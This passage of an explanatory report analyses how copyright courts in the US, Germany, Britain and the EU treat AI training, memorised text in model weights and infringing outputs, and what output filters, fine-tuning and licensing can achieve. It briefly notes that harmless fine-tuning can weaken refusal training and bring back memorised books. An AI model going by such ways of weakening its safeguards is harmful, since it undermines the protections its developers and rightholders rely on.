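Filters can distort both image and text data. Filtering removed pages about LGBTQ topics from Google's C4 text dataset, much as it removed pictures of women from DALL·E 2's training data, and a text developer could correct a similar imbalance by reweighting the data. The damage to Stable Diffusion 2.0 is less useful for predicting the effects of a weapons filter on a text model. People appear in a large share of all pictures, while advanced virology appears in few documents, so a developer can remove virology with less harm to the model's other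 abilities.

Concept erasure is fragile in image generators, much as protections are in text models, where harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals and bring back memorised books. But the percentages from the image experiments don't apply to text models, because most of those experiments used 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion and tested whether a subject was recognisable, not whether a model could reproduce a passage or explain a dangerous procedure.

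Output filtering is easier for images than for text. An image service can check a finished picture before the user sees any of it, and one picture is often enough to identify a character. A chatbot usually displays its answer as the model writes it, often before there is enough text to reveal a copied plot. Negative prompts also have no close equivalent in text. The nearest method, R-CAD, steers a model away from a protected passage's wording but not from its story.

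## Where courts find the infringement: in training, in the model or in the output

Disney and Universal accuse Midjourney of copying their characters twice, once in training and again in the pictures it generates. Copyright owners in other cases also claim that the trained model is itself a copy. Each claim calls for a different protection. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Cooper and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley report that more than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI were pending in 2026. Most challenged training, but a growing number concerned outputs.

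### Copying to train a model

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco distinguished training on books from keeping a library of pirated ones in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated ones. Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, because the model learned from them to write new text, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use. But he held that fair use did not cover the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirated copies, even though Anthropic had used some of them for training.

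Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the authors' books. This did not change the result, because the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and users to prevent that. He added that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The filter therefore helped Anthropic defend the training. It did not help against the claim over the pirated library, and refusal training or unlearning would not have helped either. Anthropic could have avoided that claim only by buying or licensing the books or by doing without them.

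Anthropic settled the piracy claim later that year for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 for each of some 482,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over Claude's outputs. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's reasoning on fair use.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also ruled for the developer, but he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful. His main concern was market dilution, in which a model floods the market with new works that compete with the ones it learned from. A model trained on romance novels might produce thousands more without copying a scene or a character, and human authors might still lose many sales. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that this was happening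 to their books.

Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce too many competing books. Lemley and Cooper also say that dilution is not the law. They cite a case in which a court called a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers a legitimate competitor, even though it took sales from Sony. Lemley has represented both Meta and Anthropic in these lawsuits, though he had no clients when the article appeared. The U.S. Copyright Office agrees with Chhabria, so the question is open.

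A filter that blocks infringing output can't prevent market dilution, because the competing novels don't resemble any existing work closely enough to infringe. If courts accept the dilution theory, a developer will have to act at the training stage, by licensing the books or leaving them out of the training data.

Chhabria also considered whether Llama reproduced the plaintiffs' books. Even with prompts designed to extract text, it produced no more than about 50 words from any of them, which counted in Meta's favour. But this result depended on who was suing, because Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more of *Harry Potter*, whose author was not a plaintiff, than of the lead plaintiff's *Sandman Slim*.

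The first US appeal court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. It developed the tool with material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise the points of law in a court decision. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

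Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A sentence that restates a judge's legal point leaves little room for originality. This argument would not help a developer who trained on novels.

Ross's tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court decisions and never showed them a headnote. The trial judge counted this in Ross's favour on one of the four fair use factors, but Ross still lost because it had used the headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw. Even a perfect output filter would not have changed the result, and Ross would have needed a licence or other training material.

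It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case and called it an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, expects the reasoning to spread (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). A newspaper could argue that a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes with it as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw. The developer would reply that a chatbot also writes code, translates letters and does much else that no newspaper offers. The Third Circuit's rulings don't bind the courts in New York and California, where the biggest cases are.

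One of those cases is the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which a court in Manhattan is hearing together with claims by authors and other publishers. Both companies have asked for summary judgment, which lets the court decide questions without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a decision in November 2026.

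The US Justice Department supports OpenAI and Microsoft, and told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In October, the news organisations asked the judge not to rule that training is fair use, and argued that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

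Several of the outside briefs attack the market dilution theory. If the judge rejects it, evidence about copied text will matter more, including OpenAI's figure of 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million conversations. The filters that help keep such figures low will also matter more. If he accepts the theory, the publishers could win even if ChatGPT had never repeated a sentence of theirs.

### Copies inside the model

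Courts paid little attention to the trained model itself until November 2025. Some American plaintiffs had claimed that a model is a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, of everything it trained on. Courts generally rejected this because an adaptation has to resemble the original, and Judge Chhabria called the claim "nonsensical". Plaintiffs can more easily argue that a model contains copies of the works it has memorised, and two European courts considered versions of that argument within a week of each other.

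In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court concluded on 11 November 2025 that ChatGPT's weights contained copyrighted song lyrics, and treated this as an infringement separate from the outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts.

OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, an EU rule that permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The court accepted that the exception may cover copies a developer makes to prepare and analyse a training set. But it held that storing whole lyrics in the finished model goes beyond analysis. A German developer could therefore train lawfully and still infringe if its model memorised too much.

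The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v. Suno*, a case about an American company whose software generates songs. The case concerned six compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) quotes a law firm's list of the four infringements the court found. Each one calls for a protection at a particular stage:

| What the court treated as infringement | What might have prevented it |
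|---|---|
| Copying the songs in the United States for training | Licensing the songs or leaving them out |
| Memorising them in a model in Germany | The same, or training that keeps the model from memorising them |
| Offering that model to the public | The same |
| Reproducing the songs in outputs and delivering them to users | An output filter, or any of the above |

The judges applied American law to the copying in the United States and explained fair use to German readers in 30 pages. They decided against Suno, which had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs. As in Alsup's distinction, how the developer got the works counted against it.

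On memorisation, the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some of the original to save space, but an MP3 of a song is still a copy of it. The comparison is fair for a song that anyone can get out of the model with a simple request, but weaker for one that appears once in thousands of attempts, because an MP3 plays the same song every time.

The High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs, partly because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge rejected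 this claim because the model's weights don't store the photographs, and a single training image has only a small effect on the weights.

The Freelance describes the Munich and London rulings as directly contradictory. Their reasoning does conflict, but the courts also had different evidence. GEMA had lyrics that the model had reproduced almost unchanged, while Getty's argument didn't depend on showing that anyone could recover its photographs from the weights. A British court might decide differently about a language model that could reproduce a novel, and a German court might find no copy in a model that had only learned what photographs look like.

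The courts haven't settled this dispute. OpenAI's appeal in Munich was pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, and in December 2025 the judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal. The Munich court is also a court of first instance, so its view doesn't bind other German courts.

If the Munich view prevails, developers will have to prevent memorisation during training. They could deduplicate the data, use a method such as the goldfish loss, or leave works out, and then test the weights before release. An output filter would still prevent infringement in the answers but not in the model. Under the London view, a developer who trained abroad could rely much more on filters.

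### How easy it has to be to get the work out

US courts haven't decided whether memorised works in a model are copies. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They call this prediction tentative and don't think that rule makes good policy.

Lemley and Cooper begin with the US Copyright Act, under which an object counts as a copy only if a work is "fixed" in it. But the Act also says a work is fixed only when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this definition means that no unauthorised copy could infringe. Courts have ignored this mistake for decades, and Lemley and Cooper infer that judges will have to rely on the law's purpose and on comparisons with older technology.

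Lemley and Cooper suggest that the important difference between a word processor and a file containing a novel is how much of the novel a person has to supply to get the rest out. A word processor such as Microsoft Word can produce the text of any novel, but only if the user types it in, while the file produces the whole text when the user opens it by name.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, because prompting it with the book's first few words generates nearly all of the book, with the same result every time. It doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current tests can show. Works between these two are harder to classify, because a passage might appear only once in a thousand attempts. If the model stored a copy of that one answer, it would seem to store the other 999 as well, along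 with every other answer it might give. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the model probably holds only the ingredients of such a work and makes the copy when it generates the text.

They acknowledge a problem with this reasoning. If the memorised passage has a probability of one in a thousand and each alternative has a probability of one in a hundred million, the passage is 100,000 times as likely as any alternative, which makes it hard to treat as just another possible answer. How easily the same passage can be extracted from the same weights also depends on who controls how the software chooses tokens.

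Haviv and colleagues reject the whole approach because they doubt that extracting text from a model shows that the model contains a copy. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system supplies much of the result. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, since the model itself generates the text, and that careful tests rule out the prompt as its source. They have some sympathy with the view that the law should ignore copies nobody sees, but they doubt that US law does so now. Courts protect works that haven't reached the public, such as unpublished letters.

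### Why suppression could have legal value

If the test is ease of extraction, a developer benefits from making memorised text harder to extract, even if it remains in the weights. Fine-tuning might, for example, cut the probability that a model outputs a passage from one in two to one in a million. The information may still be in the weights, as the experiments on fine-tuned chatbots suggest, but on Lemley and Cooper's reasoning the model might no longer contain a copy in the legal sense. That conclusion is harder to reach on the Munich court's reasoning, though the court also relied on lyrics that were easy to obtain.

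An output filter doesn't change the model, so it can't affect this question directly, but it might support two defences. One is that the copying is *de minimis*, or too trivial to count as infringement. Courts have excused films that briefly show a whole artwork in the background, because viewers would hardly notice it. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a judge might also excuse a model's copy of a book if users can't practically get the text past a filter. No court has applied the rule this way, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study that found the defence usually fails. The other defence is fair use. If the stored text never reaches anyone and only helps the model write new text, the arguments that courts accepted for training may also apply to the copy.

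It is unclear how courts would treat a book that someone can recover from a model only after further fine-tuning. Lemley and Cooper note that fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model that reproduces the book is no longer the one the developer supplied. The developer could argue that its model therefore held no accessible copy. The copyright owner would answer that the original weights must already have held the text. If the developer sold fine-tuning as a service, its argument would be weaker, because customers could extract the book by ordinary use of its product.

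The test would also make whether a model is lawful depend on the state of research. If researchers found a better way to extract text, a model that had been lawful could be found to contain an infringing copy, even though nobody had changed it. A developer could reduce this risk by preventing memorisation.

Open-weight developers face the greatest legal risk, because a judge is more likely to find extraction straightforward when users control the software. Each download would also make and distribute another copy of every work in the model. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat these developers more harshly, but think a strict application of the law leads to that result. They would prefer a rule under which courts ignored the model and considered only whether its outputs infringe, which would let filters provide more of the protection.

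### Copies in the output

Outputs raise the most familiar copyright question, which is whether one work is too similar to another. US courts have refused to treat every output as an infringing adaptation of the training data, most recently in a May 2026 ruling on the music generator Udio. But they have let claims against OpenAI proceed where plaintiffs point to outputs that resemble their works. In these cases, a developer can respond with a filter or fine-tuning that makes copying rarer.

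The EU's highest court is considering AI outputs for the first time in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company publishes a free Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023, it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summary described a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

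Gemini answers questions about the news by searching the web, so the case doesn't concern memorised text. Like Company relies on an EU right, separate from ordinary copyright, that gives press publishers control over the online use of their publications.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the court, proposed that anyone, including a chatbot, should be free to repeat facts. But in his view, a chatbot can infringe if it gets an article by circumventing a paywall or another effective technical barrier. It can also infringe if its answer recognisably reuses the article's way of telling the story, so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original.

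According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if this kind of copying is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken suitable measures to counter the copying credibly and effectively. A good output filter could therefore determine whether the provider is liable at all, whereas in an American training case it is only one part of a fair use defence.

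A filter that matches exact words probably wouldn't be enough, because Szpunar doesn't think paraphrasing exempts an answer from the law. But filtering these answers is easier than detecting memorised text, because the service knows which article it has just retrieved and can compare the answer with it, without an index of every protected work. The service also has to control its crawler, since filtering answers doesn't excuse bypassing a paywall.

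Google also gained a good deal from the opinion, which Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented as a defeat for the company. Szpunar thinks that Like Company's example probably doesn't infringe. He also considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answers them anyway and concludes that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works, though he warns that some of his answers are provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

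Suno might still have been liable under his view of training, because the exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access, and the Munich court found that Suno had got past YouTube's restrictions. Rightholders can also opt out, so a developer that relies on the exception still has to check its sources before pretraining.

Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly allow chatbots to use them. Szpunar's opinion rejects this argument, which would give publishers more power to demand payment. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. The right to refuse may be worth little to a small site that depends on Google for its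 readers.

The opinion doesn't bind the court's judges, who began deliberating after receiving it. If they agree with it, providers of chatbots that search the web will have a strong reason to add output filters in Europe, whatever they have done about their training data.

### What a court can order

Damages can be very large because US law lets a court award a sum for each infringed work without proof of loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The settlement in *Bartz* came to about four times the minimum per work. The table applies the same rates to the works in the *New York Times* case.

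| | At $750 a work | At about $3,100, as in the settlement | At $150,000 a work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,000 books in *Bartz* | $362 million | $1.5 billion | $72 billion |
| 10.8 million works in the *New York Times* case | $8.1 billion | $33.5 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The bottom row shows possible damages, not a predicted award. The companies will owe nothing for training if it was fair use. Only works registered in time qualify for these sums, and a court may count many articles in one publication as a single work.

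These sums depend on the number of works, not the number of copies. If training infringes, a good output filter might lead a court to choose a figure near the bottom of the range, but the developer would still owe at least the minimum for each work.

A court can also order a developer to stop producing particular outputs. *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* (The Munich Eye) reports that the court forbade Suno to generate close imitations of the six songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages. A hosted service can try to obey such an order by adding a filter, without giving up its model. Getty dropped its claim once Stability AI had blocked the relevant prompts, which suggests that filtering can satisfy a copyright owner who objects only to outputs. However, an order limited to specific songs gives little help to the owners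 of other songs.

The most drastic remedy is the destruction of infringing copies, which US courts can order. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its works. Whether a model is a copy matters most for this remedy, since a judge who finds that it isn't has much less reason to order its destruction. In *Bartz*, Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files but kept its models.

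Lemley and Cooper think there are good reasons for judges not to destroy models, which also contain a lot of material that doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Removing only the infringing works would be a milder remedy, but unlearning can't reliably do that. It is also hard for a developer to find out which works it would have to remove or license. The study of books in Llama models used more than a year of graphics processor time to test about 0.1% of the Books3 collection. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take roughly a thousand processors running for a year. A large company could afford that, but Books3 is only a small part of Llama's training data.

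An order to destroy a model also works only while the developer controls it. A court could make Meta delete its own copies of Llama 3.1 70B, but not the copies other people have already downloaded.
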